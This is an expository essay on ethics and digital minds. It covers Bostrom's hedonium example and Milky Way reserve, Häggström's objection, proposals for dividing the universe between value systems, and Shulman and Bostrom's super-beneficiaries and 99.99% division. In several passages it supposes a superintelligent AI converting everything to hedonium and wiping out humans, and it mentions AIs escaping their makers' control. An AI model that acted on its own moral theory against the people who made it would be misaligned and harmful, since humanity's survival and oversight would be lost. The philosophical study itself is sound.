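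The passage is good evidence of what Bostrom himself wanted in 2014. He still wants humans to survive, even though he assumes that the all-hedonium outcome is better and that bringing it about would be right. He is also willing to turn nearly everything else within reach into hedonium. That would not divert resources in the usual sense, because no living human uses or needs those galaxies.

### Häggström's objection

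Häggström doubts that choosing the reserve is consistent with placing great weight on morality. He imagines Bostrom writing the last lines of the AI's program and deciding between the two outcomes. Perhaps 10²⁴ beings would thrive in a human Milky Way, whereas 10⁴⁵ even happier beings could exist in a converted one for a comparable time. By the moral standard assumed in the example, choosing the human Milky Way would be many orders of magnitude worse than every other immoral act in Earth's history.

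Bostrom defended the reserve by saying that it achieves nearly as great a good "in fractional terms". Häggström replies that the other galaxies are irrelevant because they are the same in both outcomes. The outcomes differ only by the welfare of a converted Milky Way minus the welfare of a human one. That difference is a small fraction of total welfare, but a totalist cares about its absolute size. Häggström compares the fractional defense to excusing a murder on the grounds that more than 7 billion other people are still alive.

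This objection is sound against anyone who defends the reserve as a totalist. The comparison with murder is less apt on a person-affecting view, where the only killing would come from converting the Milky Way, since that would kill everyone in it.

Häggström does not recommend the all-hedonium option. He shares Bostrom's intuition in favor of the reserve, but admits that in such extreme circumstances he might give in to the argument he criticizes. He also considers a grimmer case in which the AI discovers that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. An AI devoted to the same theory would then exterminate all sentient life and oppose a reserve for humans.

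### Possible replies

In Bostrom's example, the AI knows which moral theory is true, but the people who build such an AI would not, and their uncertainty gives them a reason to keep the reserve. The strength of that reason depends on how they compare theories. If they measure everything in numbers of happy beings, totalism nearly always outweighs the other theories. Even with a credence of 1% in totalism, the 10⁴⁵ beings in Häggström's illustration count as 10⁴³, far more than the 10²⁴ in the human galaxy.

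Another method puts each theory on its own scale, with 0 for its worst option and 1 for its best. The result is then very different:

| Option | Hedonistic totalism | A view that puts human survival first |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonium everywhere | 1 | 0 |
| Hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way | 0.99999999999 | 1 |
| No hedonium | About 0 | 1 |

Someone 99% confident in totalism would score converting everything at 0.99 and reserving one galaxy for humans at almost exactly 1. The reserve scores higher as long as they give the human-centered view a credence of more than about one in a hundred billion. Two theories with no common unit have to be compared somehow, and fractions are one way to do it, though Häggström is right that they mean nothing within totalism. Someone who instead acts on the theory they find most likely would convert everything even at 51% confidence in totalism.

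Value might instead have an upper limit. Suppose that N galaxies of hedonium are worth N ÷ (N + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The first galaxy then adds about a thousandth, and the hundred-billionth adds about 10⁻¹⁹. Contrary to Häggström's argument, what happens in other galaxies then matters to the choice. But if human happiness counts only as a dilute form of the same pleasure, converting the last galaxy is still a slight improvement. A defender of the reserve also has to claim that human civilization has a different kind of value that hedonium can't supply.

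This reply also gives up the total view. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) test limited and unlimited theories of value by the gambles each would justify. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people and ask whether it achieves most of what is possible. They conclude that it does not, though they acknowledge in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* that intuition suggests otherwise. They find that most plausible views, including those with an upper limit on value, are "fussy" about what counts as a near-best future, so a theory with an upper limit can still rate a pleasant human world as far from the best possible.

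Bostrom replies that morality does not always come first for him. Most people live this way to some extent. Someone who spends $4,000 on a vacation could have used it to save a life with bednets, and few would say that this person cares nothing for morality. Häggström objects that reserving the galaxy means giving up 10⁴⁵ lives instead of one. Mogensen's rejection of the Stakes Principle may help here, since he denies that personal permissions disappear when the stakes become large. But the example assumes the truth of strict utilitarianism, which contains no such permissions. Bostrom therefore openly prefers human survival to doing what is right, and humanity's survival would depend on whoever programs the AI sharing that preference.

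People who believe in rights can reject the example's starting point. If killing everyone to make room for hedonium is wrong, then any theory that requires it is false, and an AI that had worked out what was right would not do it.

### Dividing the universe between moral views

Bostrom imagines one person choosing for everyone. Later writers have asked whether groups with different values could agree on a similar division. *Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, proposes giving the nearer part of the reachable universe to "mundane" values, such as raising children or enjoying weekends with friends, and the distant part to "exotic" ones, such as maximizing total wellbeing. People with mundane values need limited space and want it close to home, while those with exotic values gain from every additional galaxy and can wait billions of years for it.

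In the essay's simple model, ordinary people value the near resources at 100 points and the distant resources at 1, and the maximizers value them the other way around. If each side starts with half of both, each has 50.5 points. If they trade until ordinary people hold all the near resources and the maximizers hold all the distant ones, each has 100. Two standard solutions from bargaining theory select this trade, one because it maximizes the product of the two sides' gains and the other because it gives them equal proportional gains.

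The model's result depends heavily on its assumption of an equal split at the start. If the maximizers could take everything, they would already have 101 points, and ordinary people could offer them nothing better. The AI in Bostrom's example is in this position, so humans could bargain over its goals only before switching it on.

In an August 2025 passage quoted in the essay, MacAskill imagines a similar division, in which most people turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while a smaller group of total utilitarians takes all the other accessible galaxies. Each side would get close to the best future it could hope for, and trade might produce this result even if one group were much smaller than the other. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, gives environmentalists and total utilitarians as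 another example of groups that could trade. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill call partial moral agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a mostly great future, though only under the right conditions.

These proposals suggest a different answer to Häggström. A totalist who shares power with people who want to live can accept the reserve in exchange for the other galaxies. Leaving the Milky Way alone is then the best available option even for a totalist, because refusing the deal would risk much more. This works even if the totalist doesn't care about the humans, but only if the humans have enough power to make their consent worth bargaining for.

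A commenter objected that *Stratified Utopia* worked backward from an appealing picture and gave little reason to expect it. The commenter thought a war over values would end with one side taking everything. The author agreed that the criticism was fair and put the chance of the division the essay describes at 5 to 10%. The essay reaches about 5% by multiplying four guesses: 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that both kinds of values have comparable influence when resources are divided, 45% that their holders still want different things by then, and 30% that the arrangement lasts.

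The commenter also pointed out that some people care about what happens in places they don't control. A person who sees wild nature as full of suffering can't accept a reserve of wild animals in exchange for distant stars, and someone else may find a world managed entirely by AI unbearable. The author replied that people preoccupied with suffering usually care about the whole universe, so the distant part would matter more to them, but conceded that such a trade wouldn't settle disputes over particular places, such as the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. A strict hedonist might also want to prevent the ordinary suffering inside a human galaxy.

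The agreement would be harder to keep than to make. Once the maximizers had converted every other galaxy, the Milky Way would be worth as much to them as before, since E drops out of Häggström's comparison. Strict totalists would then have a reason to break the agreement unless something enforced it. The essay suggests binding contracts, perhaps enforced by an AI that can make credible commitments, or a technology that makes territory easier to defend than to seize. Its author prefers dividing space to dividing time, because if time were divided, someone would eventually tell the humans that their million years were over.

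Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that extortion could cancel or reverse the gains from compromise. A commenter on Shulman's 2012 post had already described how a faction that wanted more resources could threaten to make large quantities of dolorium unless the hedonists gave it some of theirs. People who care most about suffering would be the easiest to blackmail. Any division of resources also helps only the humans who survive to receive their share, so it doesn't protect against a gamble with human survival.

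### Hedonic utilitarianism as a danger

Some people in and around effective altruism regard hedonic utilitarianism as a threat to the future. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* accepts that happy lives are good and that simulated ones might be too, but warns that utilitarians with enough technology would stop creating lives at all. If the most efficient source of pleasure turned out to be a butterfly's experience of sipping nectar, repeated an astronomical number of times, a hedonist would have to fill the universe with it.

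The post observes that longtermists nearly always describe the future in terms of lives. Bostrom's 2003 article, for instance, treats maximizing worthwhile lives and maximizing total wellbeing as roughly the same goal. The two coincide today because only living creatures feel pleasure. The post compares this to pursuing GDP because it tends to rise with welfare. Someone who would abandon GDP whenever the two diverged never valued GDP for its own sake.

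A hedonist could answer that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness may require memory, plans and a sense of oneself over time. Hedonium would then have to resemble a life. The author finds this implausible and thinks it would be a poor safeguard even if true, since it makes the value of the future depend on an uncertain fact about consciousness. A simpler view is that pleasure matters only as part of something like a life. But the author admits that if this is so, something besides pleasure probably matters, and the pleasures of some simpler animals might no longer count.

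Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a future full of blissful "happiness machines" would lose almost everything of value if friendship, knowledge and autonomy matter in themselves, while a future of rich human-like lives would be a tremendous waste of resources if only conscious experience matters. They add in *Convergence and Compromise* that theories of welfare mostly agree today because better health or more money counts as good under nearly all of them. The agreement ends once technology lets people pursue each theory's ideal separately.

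Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, adapts a well-known warning about AI in a passage that *Stratified Utopia* quotes. "Utilitarianism does not love you, nor does it hate you", he writes, but it can use your atoms for something else, in particular hedonium. The comparison is fair to a theory that requires maximizing one thing without limit, but less fair to most people who call themselves utilitarians, who also doubt their theory, keep promises and want their families to live.

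### Bostrom's cosmic host

A decade after *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2024) gave a different reason for humans not to claim everything. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft in outline form, he argues that humanity is probably not alone. An infinite universe would contain advanced civilizations somewhere, and if people live in a computer simulation, someone is running it. The "cosmic host" is his term for the beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. They might be galaxy-sized civilizations, superintelligent AIs or gods.

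The host may have norms. Bostrom compares humanity to a guest in someone's house, or to a traveler sharing a sleeping compartment with passengers who want the window open. A considerate person goes along with the others' wishes even when strong enough to refuse. Humans would likewise have moral reasons to follow the host's norms, and prudential reasons if the host could affect their interests. Bostrom concludes that people should build superintelligence to be a good "cosmic citizen", and that focusing exclusively on the welfare of humans and other terrestrial beings "may be objectionable and unwise".

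Bostrom says that cosmic norms may allow citizens to keep a portion of their resources for their own purposes, so humanity might not have to hand everything to other minds, and something like the Milky Way reserve could survive. But humans would not be entitled to set the reserve's size by their own moral theory. He lists possible ways of weighing claims, such as one vote for each person, each civilization or each unit of energy, and says that humans should not insist on the one they find fairest.

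The same principle would restrain a totalist. Bostrom suggests that a "hard maximizing mindset" might be wrong. If so, seizing the universe for hedonium would be as wrong as seizing it for humans. He also thinks human values are fairly easy to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, but a totalist who multiplies value by probability would be indifferent. A host might welcome neighbors with such modest demands, and so might prefer that humans succeed in aligning their AI.

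Bostrom also allows that the host might prefer humanity's attempt at alignment to fail, if the host consists mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control and such AIs tend to end up with the same goal. Nobody knows what the host wants or whether it exists, so the argument can't establish how much humans should keep. Bostrom mainly advises humility and cooperation, which a person could practice without accepting total utilitarianism or wanting even one galaxy of hedonium.

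## Shulman and Bostrom on digital minds that benefit more than humans

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds that live alongside humans and have claims to the same incomes, votes and natural resources. Proposals for a human reserve, by contrast, mostly concern distant galaxies that nobody uses yet. The paper defines a **super-beneficiary** as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a being, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism. It gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom used Nozick's term in an early draft but dropped it as pejorative.

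They also describe "super-patients", beings whose higher moral status makes their interests count for more than a human's. Some philosophers deny that anything could have higher moral status than a human, so the paper relies mainly on super-beneficiaries and assumes only that digital minds could have at least human status.

### Routes to a super-beneficiary

A human baby takes nine months to produce and many years to educate, whereas a fully educated digital mind could be copied as soon as hardware was available. The digital population could therefore grow exponentially until hardware or energy ran short. Competition among so many workers might push wages down to the cost of running a machine, which could be too little to keep a human alive. Firms might also delete minds whenever better versions appeared, so that huge numbers died young although they could have lived for a long time. Shulman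 and Bostrom think this would give such minds an especially strong claim to resources that would lengthen their lives.

Digital minds may also need fewer resources than humans. They need no food or medicine, and virtual housing costs less than real housing. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* supposes that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which would be 120 times as much life. Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, written for the consultancy Arb Research, complains that the paper gives little evidence for this beyond the falling price of computing. The claim is plausible if computers become as efficient as brains. World energy use is roughly 2,500 watts per person, and a digital mind running on a brain's 20 watts would need less than a hundredth of that. But Shulman and Bostrom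 don't show that hardware will become that efficient.

Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so digital minds might think thousands of times faster than humans and live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Up to a point, doubling a mind's speed takes about twice the hardware, so it adds no more life than running a second mind would. But it lets a single individual keep benefiting from more resources, whereas a rich human soon runs out of ways to buy extra years. This matters on person-affecting views because the benefit goes to someone who already exists.

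Evolution also limits human pleasure. People enjoy food less when they are full, repeated pleasures become boring, and status is enjoyable only if other people have less of it. Designers could remove these limits so that a digital mind spent nearly all its time happy. They might also make pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce, a possibility Shulman and Bostrom support with the evolutionary argument from Shulman's 2012 post. Mathers replies that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. A hedonist could accept that, but someone who thinks a good life needs a balance of different goods could not.

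Mathers also doubts that some minds can feel more intense pleasure than others, since it is hard to say what would make one mind's pleasure more intense than another's. He suggests that the most intense pleasure may be equally intense in every conscious mind. A commenter replied that someone could make a digital copy of a human brain and then alter it step by step to intensify its experiences. They added that one person's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure and another's 40 times, so treating their greatest pleasures as equal would make their worst suffering unequal. Mathers conceded that this probably rules out the simple method he had in mind.

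If welfare consists of getting what one wants, designers could create minds that are very easy to satisfy. The paper's example is a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers would not count such a strange preference toward welfare, but designers could instead give digital minds ordinary desires for love, knowledge and achievement and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources.

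Minds with superhumanly strong preferences are harder to make sense of. Standard decision theory defines the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a million changes nothing. Comparing the strength of different agents' preferences therefore requires an outside scale. If every agent gets equal weight, a thermostat may count as much as a person. If weight depends on bargaining power, the theory comes close to "might makes right". Mathers finds little argument in Shulman and Bostrom's paper that strong preferences would make a super-beneficiary, and Shulman and Bostrom call this route more problematic.

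Other theories of welfare include goods such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and moral virtue. A digital mind could have more of each than any human. It might, for example, start life with extensive moral knowledge and never do anything wrong. Mathers asks whether a mind built to have an exceptional amount of one of these goods would have much of the others.

The size of a mind may also affect how much welfare it gets per unit of hardware. If welfare grows with the square root of a mind's hardware, a mind one-hundredth the size of a human's would have a tenth of the welfare, so a hundred of them would have ten times a human's welfare on the same hardware. If welfare instead grows with size to the power of 1.5, one mind a hundred times the size of a human's would have a thousand times the welfare, or ten times as much per unit of hardware. Human-sized minds would be the best use of hardware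 only if efficiency happened to peak at that size, which Shulman and Bostrom find unlikely. Even at human size, designers could save hardware by leaving out fine visual processing, since blind people seem just as aware as sighted ones.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that there are so many routes to creating super-beneficiaries that at least one is likely to work. Mathers's doubts about pleasure and preferences weaken the case for several of these routes but have little effect on the argument from cost, because a digital mind with the same feelings as a human would still be a super-beneficiary if it cost a hundredth as much to support.

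### Efficiency and numbers

Mathers first objects that copying does not belong among these routes. A super-beneficiary is efficient at turning resources into welfare, whereas copying only makes a population larger. A million digital minds that are each as efficient as a human would have a million times one human's welfare because they used a million times the resources. Transferring a human's resources to them would not increase total welfare. Ten minds that were each 100 times as efficient as a human would be far too few to outweigh humanity, but a totalist could increase total welfare by transferring a human's resources to them.

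Mathers allows that Shulman and Bostrom may simply have put the discussion in the wrong place. Their abstract distinguishes mass-produced minds from minds with unusually strong individual claims. Numbers also strengthen the case for diverting resources to digital minds in a way that efficiency alone does not, because a fixed population may eventually have all the resources it can use, while a population that can copy itself can keep adding minds that need them.

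*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports forecasts of both developments from 67 experts. The survey defined a super-beneficiary as a digital mind with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. Respondents assumed that the first digital mind would arrive by 2040. Their median forecast was that super-beneficiaries would account for 7.5% of digital welfare ten years after that, though the most common answer was zero. The median respondent expected digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. These experts therefore expected large numbers of digital minds well before individuals with enormous capacities. One reason respondents considered for expecting super-beneficiaries was that utilitarians might create them on purpose. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the survey probably overrepresents people who take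 digital minds seriously.

### Whether to create them

Shulman and Bostrom say that on many views that value new happy lives, failing to create super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe because it would drastically reduce the value of the future. On those views, then, humans could survive and flourish for billions of years and still suffer an existential catastrophe.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar reaches the opposite conclusion about enhanced "posthumans", arguing that humans have a reason not to create them if they would have overriding claims to scarce resources. Someone who thinks morality concerns only existing people could agree. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view gives no reason to protect future generations from climate change, so most people would reject it.

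Mathers points out that this reply conflates two claims. Someone could hold that creating happy people is neutral and still think it bad to leave future people worse off, even if the choice changes who those people are. Rejecting the strict view therefore doesn't establish a reason to create super-beneficiaries. The objection is sound, though Shulman and Bostrom offer the strict view only as one possible defense of neutrality.

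Shulman and Bostrom also consider people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Depending on how they handle that uncertainty, such people might spend everything on super-beneficiaries even though they think this is probably a mistake, or reserve some resources for existing humans even though they think this is probably suboptimal. Shulman and Bostrom find the second result more plausible. Even some views that treat happy new lives as neutral and miserable ones as bad would favor creating happy super-beneficiaries to offset suffering elsewhere in the future.

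### Sharing a world with them

Person-affecting views protect humans less once super-beneficiaries exist. Shulman and Bostrom write that on a simple utilitarian view, if everyone complied, humans ought to give up all their resources and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". Hendrycks fears this kind of outcome, but Shulman and Bostrom are describing what one theory implies, and they add that many ethical views reject it. Rights-based theories often treat giving away one's own property as optional and taking other people's as wrong. Mathers adds that some of these theories may be more demanding than Shulman and Bostrom assume.

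Property rights do not settle how governments should spend taxes or who should vote. Suppose a government has $100 trillion a year for a universal basic income. Divided among 8 billion humans, that is $12,500 each. If a trillion digital minds are entitled to equal payments, everyone gets about $99 a year. The digital minds might live well on that, but humans would starve. If the government instead paid for whatever produced the most benefit, it might buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

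Mathers replies that equal treatment does not require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people extra benefits because they have greater needs, and few people consider this unfair to others. Humans could receive more on the same grounds. This solves the problem of equal payments but not of unlimited copying. If a human needs $2,000 a year and a digital mind $50, supporting the humans costs $16 trillion and leaves enough for 1.68 trillion digital minds. Beyond that number, the budget cannot support everyone.

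Democracy raises a similar problem, because digital minds could outvote humans and rewrite the laws on property. Shulman and Bostrom see favoring humans and limiting digital reproduction as the two main ways to avoid this. They are wary of favoring humans. States favor their own citizens over needier foreigners, but people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals. Favoring one's own community might not favor humans either, since a digital assistant could be more involved in someone's life than a human stranger on another continent.

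Shulman and Bostrom propose two principles against discrimination. If two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, they should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Mathers notes that this still allows some distinctions based on physical material. Someone who thinks only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept both principles and still deny digital minds any moral status.

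Limits on reproduction seem to pass the tests. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably set quotas or require parents to show that they could support the children. If people could copy themselves, constitutions might make all copies of a person share one vote. Applying the same rules to digital minds would not single them out for being digital.

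### The 99.99% division

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, and policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries. Policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

For a totalist, C is almost as good as B. Suppose humans would get 1 unit of welfare from all the resources and super-beneficiaries would get 1,000. Then A produces 1 unit, B produces 1,000, and C produces 999.9001. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that from an ordinary human perspective C may be at least 90% as good as A, because digital minds would create astronomical wealth.

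Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain the 90% figure. Presumably they assume that extra wealth helps people less as people get richer. In a simple model of how much wealth the figure requires, human welfare equals w ÷ (w + 1,000), where w is humanity's wealth as a multiple of today's. Welfare approaches 1 as wealth grows, and reaches 0.5 at 1,000 times today's wealth.

| Total wealth, as a multiple of humanity's today | Humans' wealth under C | Value of C to humans, compared with A |
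|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% of today's | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | Same as today's | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 10,000 times today's | 91% |
| 1 trillion | 100 million times today's | Over 99.99% |

A 0.01% share would make humans richer than they are now only if total wealth grew to more than 10,000 times today's level. In the earlier example, where humans and digital minds compete for the resources that support 8 billion people, that share would support only 800,000 humans.

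The result also depends on how quickly the benefits of extra wealth diminish. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount of human welfare, starting from zero at today's level. Bostrom's supercluster of 10¹³ stars gives off about 10²⁶ times the energy that humanity now uses. If wealth grew in proportion, humans would gain 26 steps of welfare under A and 22 under C, making C about 85% as good as A. If humans could keep turning resources into welfare at a constant rate, for instance by becoming digital minds themselves, C would be only 0.01% as good. Mathers points out that Bostrom raised a similar possibility in 2003, suggesting that future people might discover expensive new ways to achieve very high well-being.

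If these figures are right, both sides have a strong reason to accept C before they know who will win. A contest with equal chances of ending in A or B would be worth about 50% of the best outcome to each side, whereas C is worth 99.99% to the totalist and 90% to the defender of humans. The totalist should refuse C only if the chance of getting B is above 99.99%, and the defender of humans only if the chance of getting A is above 90%.

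As with the Milky Way reserve, the agreement is hard to maintain once one side has overwhelming power. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it. They then ask whether it is wrong to design minds to consent, since many people would object if parents engineered their children's desires in this way. They answer that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences anyway, and that a well-designed mind might want to uphold the agreement without inner conflict. They also compare protecting humans to supporting other minorities with expensive needs, including disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

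Mathers's *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* (2022) presented the 99.99% division to the Effective Altruism Forum as a compromise worth exploring. It also said that total utilitarian views would require humans to give up everything, even if this meant extinction.

### Group prioritarianism

The compromise relies on uncertainty, bargaining or a plurality of values. The philosopher Frank Hong has looked for a reason to keep humans that even a consequentialist who values only welfare could accept. But most consequentialist theories that value only welfare favor replacing a happy human with ten super-beneficiaries who each have 100 times as much welfare, since this raises both total and average welfare. Repeating the replacement eventually leaves no humans.

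Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, doesn't prevent this. If a life's value is the square root of its welfare, the human with 1 unit contributes 1, while the ten super-beneficiaries with 100 units each contribute 10 each, or 100 altogether. Hong therefore applies the extra weight to groups instead of individuals. On his theory, group prioritarianism:

goodness = g(total welfare of digital minds) + g(total welfare of humans)

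The function g always increases with a group's welfare, but by less and less. A small increase in human welfare can therefore do more good than a much larger increase for super-beneficiaries who already have enormous welfare.

Suppose super-beneficiaries are k times as efficient as humans, and g is the square root function. If x is the humans' share of resources and y is the digital minds' share, the best division maximizes √(ky) + √x. At the maximum, shifting a small amount of resources to either group would not increase the total. This condition holds when y = kx, so humans get 1 ÷ (k + 1) of the resources. Other choices of g give very different shares.

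| Value of a group's welfare W | Humans' share if k = 1,000 | Humans' share if k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| W (the total view) | 0 | 0 |
| W to the power of 0.9 | 1 part in 10²⁷ | 1 part in 10³⁶ |
| Square root of W | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Logarithm of W | 50% | 50% |

With a square root and k = 10,000, the theory produces the 99.99% division. But the theory doesn't require a square root, and a slightly different function leaves humans with almost nothing. Even a function favorable to humans can support diverting resources from them. If humans start with all the resources and k is 1,000, the square-root version implies that 99.9% of those resources should go to digital minds. If the original resources were only enough for 8 billion people, the remaining 0.1% supports 8 million.

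The division into groups matters just as much. The theory becomes totalism if everyone belongs to one group, and ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group. Hong thinks differences between groups should count when they help explain large differences in welfare. This would put humans and super-beneficiaries in separate groups, but he leaves a full account for later. If the same principle divided digital minds into 1,000 groups, the humans' share under the logarithmic version would fall from 50% to about 0.1%.

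Creating new groups causes another problem, because the formula could rate a world as better merely for containing one more group. Hong therefore treats populations with different groups as incomparable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. This removes any reason to create super-beneficiaries. But it also makes a world of humans alone no better than a world of super-beneficiaries alone, so the theory provides no objection to replacing humans with super-beneficiaries in a single step. It provides an objection to wiping out humans in a mixed world only if humanity still counts as a group, with zero welfare, after the last human dies.

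The theory also protects humans only as a group. Because it adds up welfare within each group, it could imply that replacing the people now alive with happier humans would be better. It shows that someone who cares only about welfare need not want a universe without humans, but it gives living people much weaker protection than a right against being killed.

### The later Propositions

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) repeat the three policies and add minimum shares for humans. They present the whole list as tentative. They write that there is a plausible case for giving everyone at least a fantastically good life. They find the case weaker for giving each person a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, and weaker still for giving existing humanity a significant fraction, such as 10%.

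If the accessible universe has a hundred billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, even a quadrillionth of it comes to about ten million stars per person.

| Proposal | Humans' share | Equivalent in galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way reserve | 0.000000001% | 1 |
| A quadrillionth for each of 8 billion people | 0.0008% | 800,000 |
| Policy C | 0.01% | 10 million |
| A tenth for existing humanity | 10% | 10 billion |

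The 10% share would require a totalist to give up a thousand times as much as policy C would. A totalist motivated only by bargaining would accept it only if the chance of getting everything were below about 90%. Bostrom and Shulman suggest, as *Stratified Utopia* does, that totalists could take their share in distant galaxies.

They also want superintelligent digital minds to exist, thrive and play a major role in shaping the future. To protect humans, they propose regulating digital reproduction and either changing the principle of one person, one vote or preventing people from mass-producing voters. They warn that a fast digital society could have wars and revolutions far more often than a human one. At 1,000 times human speed, an upheaval once every 100 subjective years would occur about every five weeks, or around 800 times in an 80-year human life. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that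 human security would require extremely stable institutions, perhaps enforced by AIs built to uphold treaties.

The list had a mixed reception on LessWrong. Davis (2022), in *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, liked several of its ideas, such as archiving retired AIs so that someone could later revive them, but found it too conservative and too inclined to treat AIs like humans. Davis also observed that the 99.99% division doesn't depend on super-beneficiaries. An AI that wanted only paperclips would do almost as well with 99.99% of the universe as with all of it, and humans would still be extremely rich. The difficulty is making such a deal and knowing that it will hold. One of the authors replied that the list was what remained of an abandoned book project, which they had decided to publish as a working outline.

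### Near-term estimates

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a January paper from the research organization Rethink Priorities, forecasts much smaller populations than Bostrom's cosmic estimates. Shiller counts AI systems that show enough of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to interact with an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. The count may therefore include systems that are not conscious.

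One method estimates how many people or firms will want such systems for each of many uses, including friendship, teaching, research and office work.

| Year | Median | Mean | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

The means are much higher than the medians because of unlikely scenarios in which AI researchers, workers or inhabitants of simulations become extremely numerous. The high estimate adds the 97.5th percentiles for all the uses, so it describes a future in which every use is near its upper limit.

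Shiller's other method starts from the supply of computing power. If 0.01% of it went to digital minds, moderate growth would support about 44 million in 2030 and 532 million in 2035. Shiller concludes that demand will probably limit the population more than hardware will. Human demand for companions, for example, depends on the number of humans and their free time, whereas demand for digital researchers might have no clear limit.

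Many of the systems would be inactive most of the time. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend runs for six hours a week, so a billion of them would be equivalent to about 36 million running continuously. Shiller's method also does not require superhuman efficiency, so a population that is large by this count could contain no super-beneficiaries.

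## What the community's main funders have said and paid for

A few philanthropic funders pay for much of the independent work on AI safety, and some of the people who direct that money have written about digital minds and the long-term future. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures.

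### Karnofsky on digital people

Holden Karnofsky was co-leading Open Philanthropy in July 2021, when he published *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay on how digital people could change the world. He mostly assumes that digital people would be conscious, have human rights and be able to do most of what humans do. They would differ from biological humans mainly because software is easy to copy, speed up and place in virtual surroundings.

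The world economy has doubled every few decades over the past century. Karnofsky thinks that if people could copy themselves, it might double every year or even every month until it reached physical limits. Digital people could also settle space much more easily than biological humans, since they could live wherever computers run. He expects "staggeringly large" numbers of digital people but gives no estimate of his own. In a footnote to the version of *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* on his blog, Cold Takes, he refers readers to Bostrom's 2003 figures and calls them extremely speculative.

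Karnofsky spends more of the essay on how well these people would live. Whoever controlled a digital person's surroundings would have almost unlimited power over them. If server owners could run whatever they liked, they might force copies of people to work, experiment on them or share them for others to abuse. A dictator could program a virtual world to reset itself whenever the regime was about to fall, and if the server were light-years away, outsiders might never intervene. But the same control could rid a society of disease, poverty and violence, and permanently protect its members' rights.

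He concludes that a future with digital people could be very good or very bad, and that the way it begins could determine which. He wants digital people to have at least basic human rights, followed by a long period of patience and growing wisdom. He also warns against spreading through the galaxy too quickly. A totalist can agree with all of this, because adding lives that are worse than not existing lowers the total.

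Karnofsky doesn't argue for replacing anyone. His main example is a digital person much like a present-day human, perhaps copied from a human brain, and he counts stranger beings as digital people only if they are properly thought of as humanity's descendants. The essay leaves open how biological and digital people would share resources, and the rights he discusses are those of digital people. Karnofsky suggests that digital people might eventually have to leave the solar system to find enough energy and metal. By then they would presumably be using much of what biological humans need to live.

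### Keeping one moral theory from taking the whole budget

Five years earlier, Karnofsky had explained in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) why Open Philanthropy would not spend all its money according to one moral theory. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favor a certain kind of giving. One of his examples combines total utilitarianism with Bostrom's astronomical waste argument and some further premises. A donor who accepted all of these would think that preventing global catastrophes does far more good than anything else.

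Other worldviews can lead to equally sweeping claims. Karnofsky cites an estimate that a malaria charity could save one year of human life for about $100. He also estimates that campaigns to change how companies treat hens spared more than 200 from cages per dollar. If each hen's life was 25% better for two years, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at a cent each. A donor who valued a hen's year as much as a human's would find the hen campaigns 10,000 times as effective as the malaria charity. Even a donor who gave that view a 1% chance of being right would expect the campaigns to do 100 times as much good.

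Karnofsky's reply relies partly on diminishing returns. He guesses that in many causes, ten times as much money does only about twice as much good. If a standard budget does 1 unit of good when spent on any of nine worldviews and 5 units when spent on a tenth, then spending one budget on each produces 14 units, while spending all ten on the best produces 10. In this model, spreading the money is better as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others.

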